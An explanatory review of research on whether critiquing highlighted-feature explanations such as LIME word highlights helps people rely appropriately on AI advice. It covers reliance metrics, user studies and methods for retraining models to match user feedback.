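# Does Critiquing AI Explanations Help People Use AI Advice?

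## AI advice, highlighted features and how reliance is measured

In AI-assisted decision-making, a person sees a prediction or recommendation from an AI system, called AI advice, and then makes the final decision. Because the advice is sometimes wrong, designers often add an explanation to help the person judge when to follow it. A common kind of explanation highlights features, the parts of the input (words in a text, patches of an image) that most influenced the AI's prediction. Some researchers also ask people to critique the highlights by saying whether they agree that each marked feature matters, and then show them explanations revised to fit their answers.

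Lai, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Selective Explanations*, built a system of this kind for a simple task, in which a person reads a film review and decides whether it is positive or negative. The system shows the AI's prediction with the review and highlights ten words, in blue if they pushed the prediction towards "positive" and in red if they pushed it towards "negative". Darker shades mark stronger pushes. The prediction comes from BERT, a small language model from 2018. Lai and colleagues deliberately trained it on only 200 reviews so that it would make some mistakes for people to catch, and it was right on 85.2% of the test reviews.

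### Where the highlights come from

BERT outputs a prediction without reasons, so Lai and colleagues used LIME to select the ten words. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced this method in *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016). It works on any classifier because it requires only the classifier's inputs and outputs.

For example, BERT might give the invented review "slow at first but the ending is wonderful" a 90% chance of being positive. LIME makes many copies of the review with random words deleted and runs BERT on each copy. Copies without "wonderful" might score around 40%, while copies without "the" stay near 90%. LIME then fits a much simpler model to these results. This model gives each word a number, and the numbers for the words in a copy should add up to roughly BERT's prediction for that copy. Copies closer to the original review count for more in the fit, so the numbers describe how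 BERT behaves around this review, not in general. The highlighted words are those with the largest numbers, positive or negative.

The scores are approximate, and their faithfulness (how accurately an explanation reflects what the model used to reach its prediction) varies. One number per word can't properly represent "not good", where the effect of each word depends on the other. Ribeiro and colleagues concede that if a model is highly non-linear even close to the input, a faithful explanation of this form may not exist. The random deletions also add noise, since a second run draws different copies. Ribeiro and colleagues thought their method fairly robust to this, whereas *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) treats the sampling as a source of uncertainty that users should not overlook. This makes critique difficult, because a user who objects to a highlight on the word "this" may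 have found a flaw in BERT or in LIME's approximation of it, and cannot tell which.

Highlights can still reveal that a model relies on irrelevant words. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to separate online posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, and it reached 94% accuracy on posts held back from training. LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject. Anyone who saw those words would have reason to doubt the prediction, despite the classifier's accuracy. Researchers hope that ordinary users will use highlights to judge individual predictions in the same way.

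### The loop, and what it might improve

Critique turns this one-way display into a loop. In the film-review version it runs as follows:

1. The user sees some reviews with the AI's prediction and highlighted words.
2. The user critiques the highlights, agreeing or disagreeing that each word is important.
3. The system uses those answers to predict which words the user would find irrelevant in other reviews.
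4. The user sees new reviews with new advice and a revised explanation, in which the supposedly irrelevant words are grey.
5. The user makes the final decision on each new review.

Other designs let the user change the explanation of the current case, or pass the user's correction to the model so that its advice changes.

Such a loop could improve the model, the user's opinion of the model, or the user's decisions. Improvement in one is weak evidence of improvement in the others, though people easily confuse them.

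Explanatory interactive learning aims to improve the model. People correct the model's explanations, engineers update the model to match, and success is measured by higher accuracy on new data. Better advice may well lead to better final decisions, even if users get no better at spotting the advice that is still wrong.

Questionnaires about trust, understanding or confidence measure the user's opinion, which can change even when their decisions don't. Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, gave 27 students visual puzzles to solve alone, then with the AI's answer, and then with an explanation, either a heatmap over the image or a written rationale. Accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% with the AI's answer and stayed about the same, at 48.8%, with the explanation. Confidence, rated on a five-point scale, barely changed with the answer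 (3.66 to 3.61) but rose to 3.81 with the explanation. A researcher who measured only confidence would have concluded that the explanations helped.

Critique helps people use AI advice if it moves their decisions toward appropriate reliance, which means following advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong.

### Counting good and bad reliance

Each decision falls into one of four cells.

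| | Advice is right | Advice is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Person follows it** | Appropriate | Over-reliance |
| **Person rejects it** | Under-reliance | Appropriate |

The two kinds of error each have a rate:

$$\text{over-reliance} = \frac{\text{cases in which the person follows wrong advice}}{\text{all cases with wrong advice}}$$

$$\text{under-reliance} = \frac{\text{cases in which the person rejects right advice}}{\text{all cases with right advice}}$$

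Many studies also report how often people agree with the AI overall. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments and found that eight reported this rate. They point out that this rate can't show whether reliance was appropriate. To see why, suppose someone judges 20 reviews, ten with correct AI advice and ten with incorrect advice, first with ordinary highlights and later with revised ones.

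| | Ordinary highlights | Revised highlights |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice followed | 8 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Wrong advice followed | 6 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| Agreement with the AI | 14 of 20 (70%) | 14 of 20 (70%) |
| Under-reliance | 20% | 0% |
| Over-reliance | 60% | 40% |
| Correct decisions | 12 of 20 (60%) | 16 of 20 (80%) |

Agreement doesn't move at all, yet the person now makes four more correct decisions out of 20.

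When there are only two possible answers, accuracy follows directly from the two error rates. If $a$ is the share of cases with right advice, $U$ is under-reliance and $O$ is over-reliance, then

$$\text{accuracy} = a(1-U) + (1-a)(1-O).$$

So the value of reducing over-reliance depends on how often the AI is wrong. Lai and colleagues gave people wrong advice on half of the reviews, in order to have enough errors to study. Under that arrangement, cutting over-reliance by ten percentage points adds five points of accuracy. At BERT's natural error rate of 14.8%, the same change in behaviour would add about 1.5. (With more than two possible answers the formula breaks down, because a person can reject a wrong answer and then pick another wrong one.)

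### What static highlights do without any critique

Experiments on critique often compare it with a static explanation, which the user can read but not change. The film-review experiments do this and have no group that saw the advice alone, so it matters whether static highlights are any better than advice alone.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *AI Knows Best?*, tested this with 95 people, 47 of them trained tutors and 48 recruited through Prolific, a website for online studies. Participants judged whether a tutor's praise of a student was effective. A 2023 version of GPT-4 supplied the advice, and the researchers picked cases so that it was right 80% of the time. Every participant judged 20 cases in each of five versions of the interface: no AI, the AI's label alone, the label with highlighted passages, the label with written reasoning, and the label with both.

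| Interface | Over-reliance: tutors | Over-reliance: online group | Under-reliance: tutors | Under-reliance: online group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 51.6% | 53.6% | 25.1% | 22.3% |
| Label alone | 66.0% | 75.5% | 20.6% | 13.4% |
| Label and highlights | 65.4% | 79.2% | 20.2% | 9.9% |
| Label and reasoning | 75.0% | 79.7% | 15.6% | 11.5% |
| Label and both | 71.8% | 83.9% | 16.0% | 8.3% |

Written reasoning made people more likely to follow the AI's advice whether it was right or wrong, which raised over-reliance and lowered under-reliance (p = .004 for each). Highlighting had no significant effect on over-reliance (p = .48) or under-reliance (p = .13), and neither kind of explanation significantly changed accuracy. Tutors took longer with highlights, about 11 seconds per case compared with about 6 with the label alone.

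The null result for highlights is tentative for two reasons. Each person saw only four cases of wrong advice per interface, so individual over-reliance scores move in steps of 25 points and the study could miss a modest effect. GPT-4 also produced the highlights by marking the passages it judged to be good praise, and those passages may not have determined its label.

In the "No AI" row, where people saw no advice, the over-reliance figure is how often they got a case wrong when the AI would also have got it wrong. This happened more than half the time. The figure for tutors who saw the label alone was 66.0%, so they would probably have made most of those errors without the AI.

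The usual remedy is to record a first decision before the advice appears. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) notes that a case in which the first decision already matches the advice carries no information about reliance, so only disagreements count. Researchers then measure how often people switch when they were wrong and the advice was right, and how often they keep their decision when they were right and the advice was wrong. Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used a procedure of this kind. Definitions still vary, though. Raees and Papangelis define over-reliance as the number of right first decisions that people changed to wrong ones, divided by the number of disagreements. This differs from the formula above, and percentages from different papers may not be comparable.

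Highlights do no better under the stricter procedure. Casolin, Salim and Newell (2024), in *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance*, had 274 people identify birds in photographs, with advice that was right in 7 cases out of 12. People who saw the advice alone switched to right advice 41.1% of the time and resisted wrong advice 88.8% of the time. With highlighted image regions, both figures were lower, at 33.1% and 83.7%, and Casolin and colleagues found no evidence of a benefit on any measure. In a second experiment with 100 students, Cohen and colleagues found that heatmaps added no significant accuracy to the AI's answer on visual puzzles, although groups of 20 were too small to detect anything but a large effect. Highlighted features did help in at least one earlier experiment, by Schemmer and colleagues. As Casolin and colleagues describe it, the highlights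 made people more willing to switch to right advice, with no significant change in how well they resisted wrong advice. Across their 22 experiments, Raees and Papangelis classed feature-based explanations as having "no effect".

One plausible reason is that people hardly look at the explanations. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2025) analysed 283 people who predicted whether university students would drop out. When the AI disagreed with someone's first choice, highlights did not significantly change the odds of switching. A bar chart of the same information multiplied the odds by about five, and a written description by about six and a half. The researchers also hid an instruction inside one explanation, and 87% of the people tested missed it. However, that case was the easiest of the set and the AI agreed with everyone's first choice, so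 these people had little reason to read on. More switching also did not mean better decisions. Among people with no experience of AI, the written description led to a switch in 76.7% of disagreements when the AI was right and in 73.3% when it was wrong.

Another possibility is that highlights affect people in two opposite ways that roughly cancel out. In *Unveiling the hidden layer*, Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues (2026) asked 200 people to judge whether each of twelve used cars was worth more or less than $15,000. All received AI advice, and 102 also saw how much features of the car had contributed to it. The researchers altered some of the car data so that the advice was right only half the time. On average, people switched from a wrong answer to a right one 0.6 times and from right to wrong 1.0 times.

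People who saw the explanations rated the AI as more transparent. Perceived transparency was directly linked to fewer harmful switches (a coefficient of −0.255) but indirectly linked to more of them (+0.428), because people who found the AI transparent also thought it more competent and held it more responsible for the outcome. Overall, higher perceived transparency was associated with more harmful switches. This plausibly explains how an explanation could both help and hurt, but the experiment supports it less firmly than the coefficients suggest. Matschak and colleagues randomised only whether people saw explanations. They measured transparency, competence and responsibility with a questionnaire after the twelve tasks, so people who had followed the AI a lot may have adjusted their opinion of it to match. Seeing explanations had a correlation of just 0.105 with harmful switches and 0.039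 with helpful ones, both below the roughly 0.14 needed for statistical significance with 200 people, so there is no clear sign that explanations changed people's decisions in either direction.

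## What people are asked to critique, and how good their critiques are

People can ignore a static explanation, but when asked to critique an explanation, they have to respond to it. How much the system learns from them depends on the kind of response it lets them give.

In the film-review system of Lai and colleagues, the critique screen lists the ten highlighted words under the review, each with an "Agree" and a "Disagree" button. For one review of a cheap science-fiction film, the words were "not", "bad", "good", "movie", "fun", "overall", "cheesy", "was", "annoying" and "watch". The user decides whether each word is an important indicator for the side its colour stands for. This combines the word's importance and its direction in a single answer, so a user who disagrees about "fun" may think the word is irrelevant, or may think it counts against the film in this review.

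Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2026), in *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust*, used several other forms of feedback. One of their systems labelled textbook passages as history or computer science and ranked the five words that contributed most. Some participants rated the relevance of those words on a five-point scale. Others also made their own top five by clicking on words in the passage to change the highlights and then reordering the list. In a separate experiment with photographs, participants deleted boxes the system had drawn around supposed faces, or drew new ones. Rebuilding a list or redrawing a box is an edit, because it changes the explanation instead of only judging it.

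| Form | What an answer can record | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Agree or disagree with each word | Whether a highlighted word matters | How much it matters, and any word the AI did not highlight |
| Rate relevance on a scale | How relevant the highlighted words are | Any word the AI did not highlight |
| Rebuild and reorder a top-five list | Missing words and order of importance | Which answer each word points to |
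| Draw, delete or move a box | Where the object is | Which details inside the box matter |
| Open-ended input | Any feature the person thinks of | What the person thinks of the AI's highlights |

Critiquing the features an AI highlights cannot reveal a feature it missed. If a review ends "I want my money back" and none of those words is among the ten highlighted words, the user has no way to point that out. *Knowing What You Cannot Explain* (Stradiotti, Teso and colleagues, 2025) proposes a mixed form that solves this problem. When the system shows only the top few features, people can flag wrong scores and also name features they expected to see. The system also learns to withhold predictions that it cannot explain well.

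People can't express some objections by agreeing or disagreeing with individual words or features. In *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations* (2026), the vast majority of people who saw word highlights on suspected fake reviews judged the highlights negatively, mainly because they had no explicit link to the AI's reasoning. Still, *A Typology for Exploring the Mitigation of Shortcut Behavior* (2022) treats marking features as important or unimportant as the standard feedback in explanatory interactive learning, with descriptions in words as a possible alternative.

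### Critique and open-ended input on the same ten reviews

Lai and colleagues directly compared critique with open-ended input. Before the main task, about 40 people critiqued the AI's highlights on ten reviews, while about 40 others read the same reviews without highlights and typed the words they considered important. The researchers chose reviews whose highlighted words also appear in many other reviews, so that each answer would be useful again later. BERT had classified eight of the ten correctly.

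People in the critique group marked an average of 51.9 different words as relevant, while people in the open-ended group supplied 11.1, or about one new word per review. Much of that gap probably comes from the format, because the critique group was given ten words to respond to for every review, and someone who pressed "Agree" every time would have had the highest count. The AI highlighted at most 100 different words for the critique group, so its average member accepted more than half of them.

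The content of the answers is better evidence of their quality. The ten words the open-ended group chose most often included "masterpiece", "good", "amazing" and "enjoyable", and none were negative. The critique group's top ten included "annoying", "waste" and "worst". The system later learned from these answers which words to grey out. For the open-ended group, the ten words it greyed out most often included "best" and "like", although both help in judging a film review.

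Lai and colleagues conclude that critique may produce more and better input, though they think better prompts or incentives could improve the open-ended lists. Critique also had failures, such as "bad" being among the ten words the system most often greyed out for the critique group.

The rejections were a bigger problem. Lai and colleagues found them unreliable, partly because people tended to reject words that pointed against the review's overall sentiment. Suppose a negative review praises the "beautiful" photography, and the system correctly highlights "beautiful" in blue, for "positive". The user sees that the review is negative and presses "Disagree". That is understandable as a comment on the review's verdict, but taken literally it means that "beautiful" is irrelevant to judging film reviews. Such errors weaken what should be an advantage of critique, since people who type in relevant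 words never say which words are irrelevant.

Lai and colleagues therefore trained the system only on the acceptances. So the critique group's advantage came from the AI reminding people of words they would not have thought of, not from people catching the AI's mistakes. People also had little chance to catch mistakes, because the AI was wrong on only two of the ten reviews.

### What annotators wrote when they could write anything

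An earlier experiment, *Explainable Active Learning (XAL)* (Ghai, Liao and colleagues, 2020), gives a better idea of what people want to say about highlighted features. It studied annotators, people who label examples so that a model can learn from them. They judged from census records whether each person earned more than $80,000 a year. The model was a logistic regression, which adds up a weighted score for each feature, and it retrained after every answer. It always selected the record for which its prediction was least certain, so the cases were hard.

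Ghai and colleagues analysed data from 36 people in three groups of 12. One group labelled records without help, one saw the model's prediction, and one saw the prediction with a bar chart of the five most influential features. The chart group also rated each explanation and could comment on it. Everyone labelled 20 records with a model that had barely started learning and 20 with a model that had learned from about 200 records.

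The chart group left 258 comments on 480 cases. About 45% of the comments, such as a bare "I agree", contained nothing usable. The rest break down as follows.

| What the comment asked for or discussed | Comments |
|---|---|
| Giving a feature more or less weight | 81 |
| Removing, reversing or adding a feature | 28 |
| Ranking or comparing several features | 12 |
| How features combine | 10 |
| How the model turns features into a decision | 6 |
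| Changes in the explanation over time | 5 |

More than half of the usable comments were about how much a feature should count, which an agree/disagree button cannot record. Such a button also cannot record remarks like one participant's comment that working hours are "not so important in farming, fishing". Only one person named a feature that was missing from the chart, though people could have done so at any time. A text box alone therefore does not stop people from overlooking features they aren't shown. For this reason, Ghai and colleagues advise against showing fewer features.

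The chart also led people to consider more factors. Annotators who saw only the prediction wrote mostly about occupation, while those who had the chart also questioned the weight given to marital status, age and gender. Highlights helped Lai and colleagues' critique group in much the same way by prompting them with negative words.

The ratings also carried some information, since people on average rated the explanation higher when the model's prediction was right than when it was wrong (p < .01). But Ghai and colleagues found no such difference when people agreed with the model, so the system could not use a low rating to detect that someone was about to accept bad advice. People who rejected a prediction tended to rate its explanation higher if the prediction was in fact right, but the evidence is weak (p = .10).

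### Does seeing the explanation anchor people?

Anchoring means that a first piece of information pulls later judgments towards it. A critique starts from the AI's own highlights, so anchoring could make people endorse features they would not have chosen themselves. We can't tell from Lai and colleagues' data whether this happened, because a person who accepts 50 words may recognise them as relevant or may just be going along with the AI.

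Ghai and colleagues found some evidence of anchoring in the income labels, and it depended on how well people knew the task, as measured by 20 practice questions. People who had done well in practice labeled more accurately when they saw an explanation with the prediction than when they saw the prediction alone, while people who had done badly labeled less accurately (p = .03 for the difference between these effects). People with low task knowledge, who most need help spotting errors, also wrongly agreed with the model more often when they saw explanations (p = .05).

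This evidence is weak. Each group had 12 people, and Ghai and colleagues tested many combinations of condition and personal characteristics, so a few results near p = .05 could be due to chance. The chart group also had to rate the explanations, so the experiment can't separate the effect of seeing an explanation from that of critiquing it.

More recently, *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) reported that crowdworkers anchored on suggestions from a large language model in a deliberately ambiguous labelling task. The paper leaves open whether experts would resist anchoring better.

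### Moving boxes onto blurred faces

Critiques of words are hard to grade because people can reasonably disagree about which five or ten matter most. Honeycutt and colleagues note that in their textbook task, "compiler" clearly suggests computer science and "the" suggests nothing, but no ranking of the top five is simply correct. Critiques of face locations are easier to grade because graders can check whether a box surrounds a face.

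*Human Cognitive Biases in Explanation-based Interaction* (Pesenti, Bogani and colleagues, 2026) reports two online experiments that used such a task, with 713 people in total. Participants saw heavily blurred photographs, each containing one face, with a box that supposedly marked the region an AI had used to decide that a face was present. They had six seconds to confirm the box or drag it onto the face, and they could not resize it. No AI was involved, and the researchers had placed the boxes themselves. In most versions of the task, 60% of the boxes were exactly on the face. The others covered a quarter of the face region or missed it completely. The researchers had used pilot tests to sort the photographs into easy and hard ones.

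The first experiment had 359 participants and one session of 40 images. The second had 354 participants and two sessions of 40 images each, with a pretend update to the AI between them. Pesenti and colleagues measured accuracy as how much of the true face region the participant's final box covered, and agreement as how much of the AI's box the participant's final box covered, both as shares.

| | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2, second session |
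|---|---|---|
| Accuracy when the AI's box was right | 80% | 84% |
| Accuracy when the AI's box was wrong | 69% | 69% |
| Accuracy on easy images | 88% | 89% |
| Accuracy on hard images | 62% | 66% |
| Agreement with right boxes, easy images | 92% | 94% |
| Agreement with right boxes, hard images | 67% | 74% |
| Agreement with wrong boxes, easy images | 14% | 28% |
| Agreement with wrong boxes, hard images | 22% | 34% |

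The agreement scores overstate how much people agreed with wrong boxes, because some wrong boxes covered a quarter of the face region and even a perfect correction would still overlap them. Given the mix of images, someone who moved every wrong box exactly onto the face would have scored about 12% in the first experiment and 19% in the second. On easy images in the first experiment, people scored close to what perfect correction would give.

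On hard images, average agreement with correct boxes was 25 percentage points lower than on easy images in the first experiment and 20 points lower in the second. People who couldn't see the face clearly often dragged a correct box away from it. Average agreement with wrong boxes was slightly higher on hard images, but the difference was not significant in either experiment.

People also corrected wrong boxes less accurately on hard images. Pesenti and colleagues' averages imply that when the AI's box was wrong, people's final boxes covered about 82% of the face region on easy images and about 55% on hard ones, in both experiments. So when the right answer is unclear, a correction is weak evidence that the AI was wrong, and even if the AI was wrong, the correction may be inaccurate too. A model trained on these corrections as if they were all accurate would learn many of the users' errors.

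The experiments can't show whether the boxes anchored anyone, because no group had to find the faces without a box. Accuracy was lower with wrong boxes than with right ones, but this could be due to anchoring or to the extra work wrong boxes require. Confirming a right box takes one click, while correcting a wrong one means finding the face and dragging the box there within six seconds.

Pesenti and colleagues mainly tested whether the order of the AI's errors affects people's feedback. In the first experiment, the share of correct boxes rose from 40% to 80% halfway through for one group, fell from 80% to 40% for another and stayed at 60% for the rest. People who saw most of the errors early agreed with wrong boxes on hard images 19% of the time, compared with 24% in each of the other groups. In the second experiment, 40%, 60% or 80% of boxes in the first session were correct, depending on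 the group, and the second session was identical for everyone. The first session had no significant effect on agreement in the second.

Order also affected accuracy in both experiments, but only by a few percentage points, and the pattern was inconsistent. Pesenti and colleagues say it may be noise. Ratings of the AI's accuracy and trustworthiness did not differ between the groups. So a bad start seems unlikely to ruin people's feedback, at least in a short task like this.

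### Errors that are hard to recognise

People also miss errors when they have plenty of time, though having only six seconds and a blurred photograph would make anyone's corrections worse. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 people to check greenhouse gas emissions figures against tables from company reports. The figures were presented as an AI's suggestions, so participants were judging advice, not an explanation. The researchers had written the figures themselves, with errors modelled on those of real language models. After the first few tables, people spent an average of 48 seconds on each.

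They caught 82% of errors such as two confused digits, and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or the wrong category of emissions. They caught 31% of errors that could be spotted only by understanding the rules for what counts as a valid figure. One suggestion was correct but looked wrong to anyone who did not know a technical distinction between two ways of counting emissions, and only 21% of people judged it correctly. As with the blurred faces, people who could not work out the right answer themselves were poor at judging the AI's answer.

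Beck and colleagues also required half the participants to enter the right figure whenever they marked one as wrong. The requirement made people reject fewer figures, both wrong and right, and hardly changed overall accuracy (68% with it, 66% without). This matters for the choice between critique and edits because a "Disagree" button lets people object without knowing the answer, whereas an edit usually requires them to supply one. Pesenti and colleagues' participants could only confirm the box or move it, so anyone who thought it was wrong but couldn't find the face had to guess.

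## How a critique becomes a revised explanation

A system's designers have to decide what changes when a user objects to a highlighted word. The simplest option is to redraw the explanation and leave the model unchanged. The system can also change the input, or the weight the model gives to parts of it, and run the model again on the same case. The most far-reaching option is to retrain the model, which can change its advice on every later case.

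| What changes | Can the AI's advice change? | What it means if a word loses its highlight |
|---|---|---|
| The display | No | The system predicts that the user finds the word irrelevant |
| The input | Yes, on this case | The model had to do without the word, or gave it less attention |
| The model | Yes, on all later cases | The model relies on the word less, if the retraining worked |

The film-review system of Lai and colleagues changes only the display. *TAB* (2024) takes the second approach and lets users intervene in what a model for images and text attends to. A newer method, *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models* (2026), changes the model's input text. If a model relies on gender to predict people's occupations from their biographies, a second language model rewrites the biography with a different gender and leaves the rest unchanged. The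 first model doesn't need retraining, but a person has to identify gender as the problem.

A user who sees a revised explanation may not know which of these things has happened. Lai and colleagues told participants that their input would help the AI "learn how you would like to reason", which could easily suggest that the AI itself would change. In Pesenti and colleagues' second experiment, people believed an update had taken place when none had. People also draw conclusions that an explanation cannot support. *Explanation Navigator* (2026) gives the example of someone who looks at a curve showing how a prediction varies with one feature and asks which feature is most important. Similarly, someone who sees grey words may be tempted to conclude, wrongly, that the AI ignored them.

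### How the film-review system chooses which words to grey out

The system uses a person's critique of ten reviews to infer which words that person would find irrelevant in other reviews. It does this in five steps.

1. Choose the ten reviews. Lai and colleagues use SP-LIME, a method that looks for examples whose highlighted words also matter in many other reviews. It gives each word a weight, which is the square root of the word's total LIME importance across the training reviews. It then picks reviews one at a time from a pool of 500, always taking the one that adds the most weight in words not yet covered. Once it has a review containing "good" and "great", another review with the same words adds little.
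2. Collect the user's answers. Every word the user accepts becomes an example of a relevant word.
3. Add examples of irrelevant words. The "Disagree" clicks were unreliable, so the system instead draws random words that the user did not select from the same ten reviews. It draws as many as the user accepted.
4. Train a small classifier to tell relevant words from irrelevant ones. Its input is a GloVe vector, a fixed list of 100 numbers for each word, arranged so that words used in similar contexts have similar lists. The classifier is a logistic regression, which turns a word's vector $v$ into a probability:
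$$P(\text{relevant}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot v + b)}}$$
Training sets the 100 weights in $w$ and the constant $b$. A user who accepted "superb" will probably also keep "excellent", even if "excellent" was in none of the ten reviews.
5. Grey out words in new reviews. BERT makes its prediction and LIME selects ten words, exactly as before. The small classifier then judges each of the ten, and those it considers irrelevant turn grey.

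The user's clicks aren't sent to BERT, so its advice on a review is the same whichever words the user accepts. LIME's scores don't change either. In the version based on panel critique, the system takes a majority vote of earlier users' answers and trains a single classifier for everyone.

The classifier is crude. For the average user who critiqued highlights, it must set 101 numbers from about 104 examples. For someone who typed 11 words of their own, it has only about 22 examples, which probably contributed to its poor choices for the open-ended group. It also uses only one vector per word, so "like" is classified the same way in "I like this film" and "it looks like a cartoon". Lai and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and suggest using vectors that depend on the surrounding sentence.

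### When greying helps and when it misleads

Suppose the AI wrongly predicts "negative" for a positive review. In this invented example, a plus sign marks a word that LIME found pushed the prediction towards "positive".

| Word | LIME score | Colour before | Colour after |
|---|---|---|---|
| gripping | +0.10 | Blue | Blue |
| loved | +0.08 | Blue | Blue |
| beautifully | +0.06 | Blue | Blue |
| dull | −0.07 | Red | Red |
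| slow | −0.05 | Red | Red |
| this | −0.09 | Red | Grey |
| was | −0.08 | Red | Grey |
| to | −0.06 | Red | Grey |
| movie | −0.05 | Red | Grey |
| and | −0.04 | Red | Grey |

At first, three of the ten coloured words point to the right answer. After the system greys out five irrelevant words, three of the remaining five do. The AI still advises "negative", but most of the coloured words now point the other way, which gives the user a reason to doubt the advice.

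This works because the critique greyed five of the seven red words, which supported the wrong answer, and none of the three blue words, which supported the right one. In general, greying raises the share of coloured words that support the right answer only if it removes a smaller fraction of those words than of the words that support the wrong answer.

Something similar happened with a real review that praised a song performed by the young Deanna Durbin, which BERT classified as negative. The words "this" and "to" stayed red for one user who had typed in words, but turned grey for one who had critiqued highlights.

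The average effect was much smaller than in the invented example. On randomly chosen reviews where the AI was wrong, greying based on panel critique raised the share of highlighted words supporting the right answer from 35.9% to 43.5%. Where the AI was right, the share rose from 77.7% to 79.2%. So greying made the highlighting less supportive of wrong advice without making it less supportive of right advice. But after greying, most of the highlighted words in a wrongly classified review still supported the wrong answer.

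Greying can also make things worse. In the review of the cheap science-fiction film, for example, the reviewer says that the acting was *not* bad. If the AI highlights "bad" and a user presses "Disagree", which is sensible for that sentence, the system ignores the click. But "bad" does not become an example of a relevant word, and step 3 may draw it as an example of an irrelevant one.

Later the same user sees a negative review that the AI wrongly calls positive. Three highlighted words, "not", "bad" and "waste", support the right answer, and seven support the wrong one. If the system greys out "not", "bad", "and", "this" and "her", only "waste" still supports the right answer, while four words support the wrong one. The share supporting the right answer falls from 30% to 20%, and the wrong advice looks more convincing than before the critique. This example is also invented, but "not" and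 "bad" were among the ten words the system greyed out most often for people who critiqued highlights.

Some errors can't be fixed either way. If the AI takes a sarcastic "great" literally, for example, the system will leave the word coloured because it is still relevant to judging a film review.

### Do grey words hide what the model used?

An explanation that leaves out words the model relied on is less faithful, even if it is easier to read. Lai and colleagues accept that this tension is fundamental. They argue that the aim is to help people process information without being overwhelmed, and that an explanation need not be perfectly faithful to be useful. Critics reply that faithfulness is essential when the stakes are high or when someone is debugging the model. Lai and colleagues agree about debugging, and suggest keeping the original highlights in such cases and adding marks to the words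 the user finds relevant.

Their main defence of the film-review design is that grey words stay on the screen, so the user can still see which words influenced the prediction. The user can indeed recognise a grey word as one of the ten LIME selected, which would not be possible if the system had removed the mark completely. But greying removes the colour that showed which way the word pushed the prediction and the shade that showed how strongly.

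In the first invented example, a careful user could notice that the colours don't match the advice and recover some of this information. The blue scores add up to +0.24 and the visible red ones to −0.12, yet the AI advises "negative", so the grey words must add up to a negative score. Their total is −0.32, nearly half of the total weight of all ten words.

No such warning appears when the coloured words agree with the advice. Suppose the AI's advice is "negative", the visible words add up to −0.25, and five words are grey. Those five might add up to −0.40, meaning the AI relied mostly on words like "this" and "was", or to +0.20, meaning it reached its answer despite them. The user sees the same screen in both cases, but has much more reason to distrust the advice in the first. Greying would also have faded words such as "Posting" and "Host", which revealed the flaw in the classifier for posts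 about religion.

So the defence holds for greying compared with deletion, but not compared with the original highlights. It is unclear how much this matters to real users, because Lai and colleagues did not test a version with the words removed or ask people what they thought grey meant. People who saw greyed explanations did report understanding the AI better than people who saw the originals, although the greyed version contains less information about it. Keeping the colours and putting a wavy underline beneath the rejected words would avoid most of the problem. Lai and colleagues mention such underlines, but their experiments used only greying.

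### Retraining the model to match the critique

Explanatory interactive learning aims to make the displayed explanation match the model. If the user says that a feature is irrelevant, the model should stop using it, and an accurate explanation will then stop highlighting it.

An early method came from Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*. It uses gradients, which measure how much the model's output would change if a feature changed slightly. A large gradient on a feature that someone has marked as irrelevant suggests that the model relies on it, so Ross and colleagues add a penalty for such gradients to the quantity that training tries to minimise:

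$$L = -\sum_{n,k} y_{nk}\log p_{nk} \;+\; \lambda_1 \sum_{n,d} A_{nd}\, g_{nd}^2 \;+\; \lambda_2 \lVert\theta\rVert^2, \qquad g_{nd} = \frac{\partial}{\partial x_{nd}} \sum_k \log p_{nk}$$

The first part is the usual penalty for wrong answers. Here $y_{nk}$ is 1 if example $n$ belongs to class $k$ and 0 if not, and $p_{nk}$ is the probability the model gives to that class. In the second part, $g_{nd}$ is the gradient with respect to $x_{nd}$, which is feature $d$ of example $n$. $A_{nd}$ is 1 if a person marked that feature as irrelevant and 0 otherwise, so unmarked features add no penalty. The last part keeps the model's parameters, $\theta$, small. The numbers $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ set how much each penalty counts.

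Ross and colleagues penalise irrelevant features rather than reward relevant ones because nobody knows in advance how large a relevant feature's gradient should be. They also chose a penalty over a ban because people's marks may be imprecise. If $\lambda_1$ is far too high, the penalty outweighs the training signal from the right answers, and the model does no better than guessing.

To test the method, the researchers added a misleading clue to a standard set of handwritten digits. Each training image had a small grey square in one corner, whose shade indicated the digit. In the test images the shade was random. A network trained normally scored 99.6% on the training images but only 55% on the test images. Without the squares, test accuracy was 96%, and it returned to that level when the researchers marked the squares as irrelevant. In a simpler task with coloured pixels, marking only 50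 images, 0.2% of the data, was enough to make the network switch to a different rule, provided that every batch of training data included some of the marked images.

Teso and Kersting (2019), in *Explanatory Interactive Machine Learning*, built this kind of correction into a repeated exchange between a model and a user. The model picks an example and shows its prediction with an explanation from LIME. If the prediction is wrong, the user gives the right answer. If the prediction is right but the explanation includes irrelevant features, the user marks those features, and the system turns each mark into new training examples. For instance, a model might correctly label a post as atheist partly because of the word "Host". When the user rejects "Host", the system can make several copies of the post with other words in its place, all still labelled "atheist". The word in that position now varies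 while the label stays the same, so it doesn't help predict the label, and the model is less likely to rely on it.

Teso and Kersting planted the same kind of corner clue in a set of 70,000 images of clothing. Accuracy on the test images was 48.2% without corrections, 82.1% with one added copy per image, 85.8% with five, and 85.3% with the gradient penalty. Adding copies works with any model, including those without usable gradients, but it doesn't help a model that is badly suited to the task. In another experiment, corrections had little effect on a classifier that tended to spread its weight over many features, but they brought another, which tended to use only a few, closer to the intended rule.

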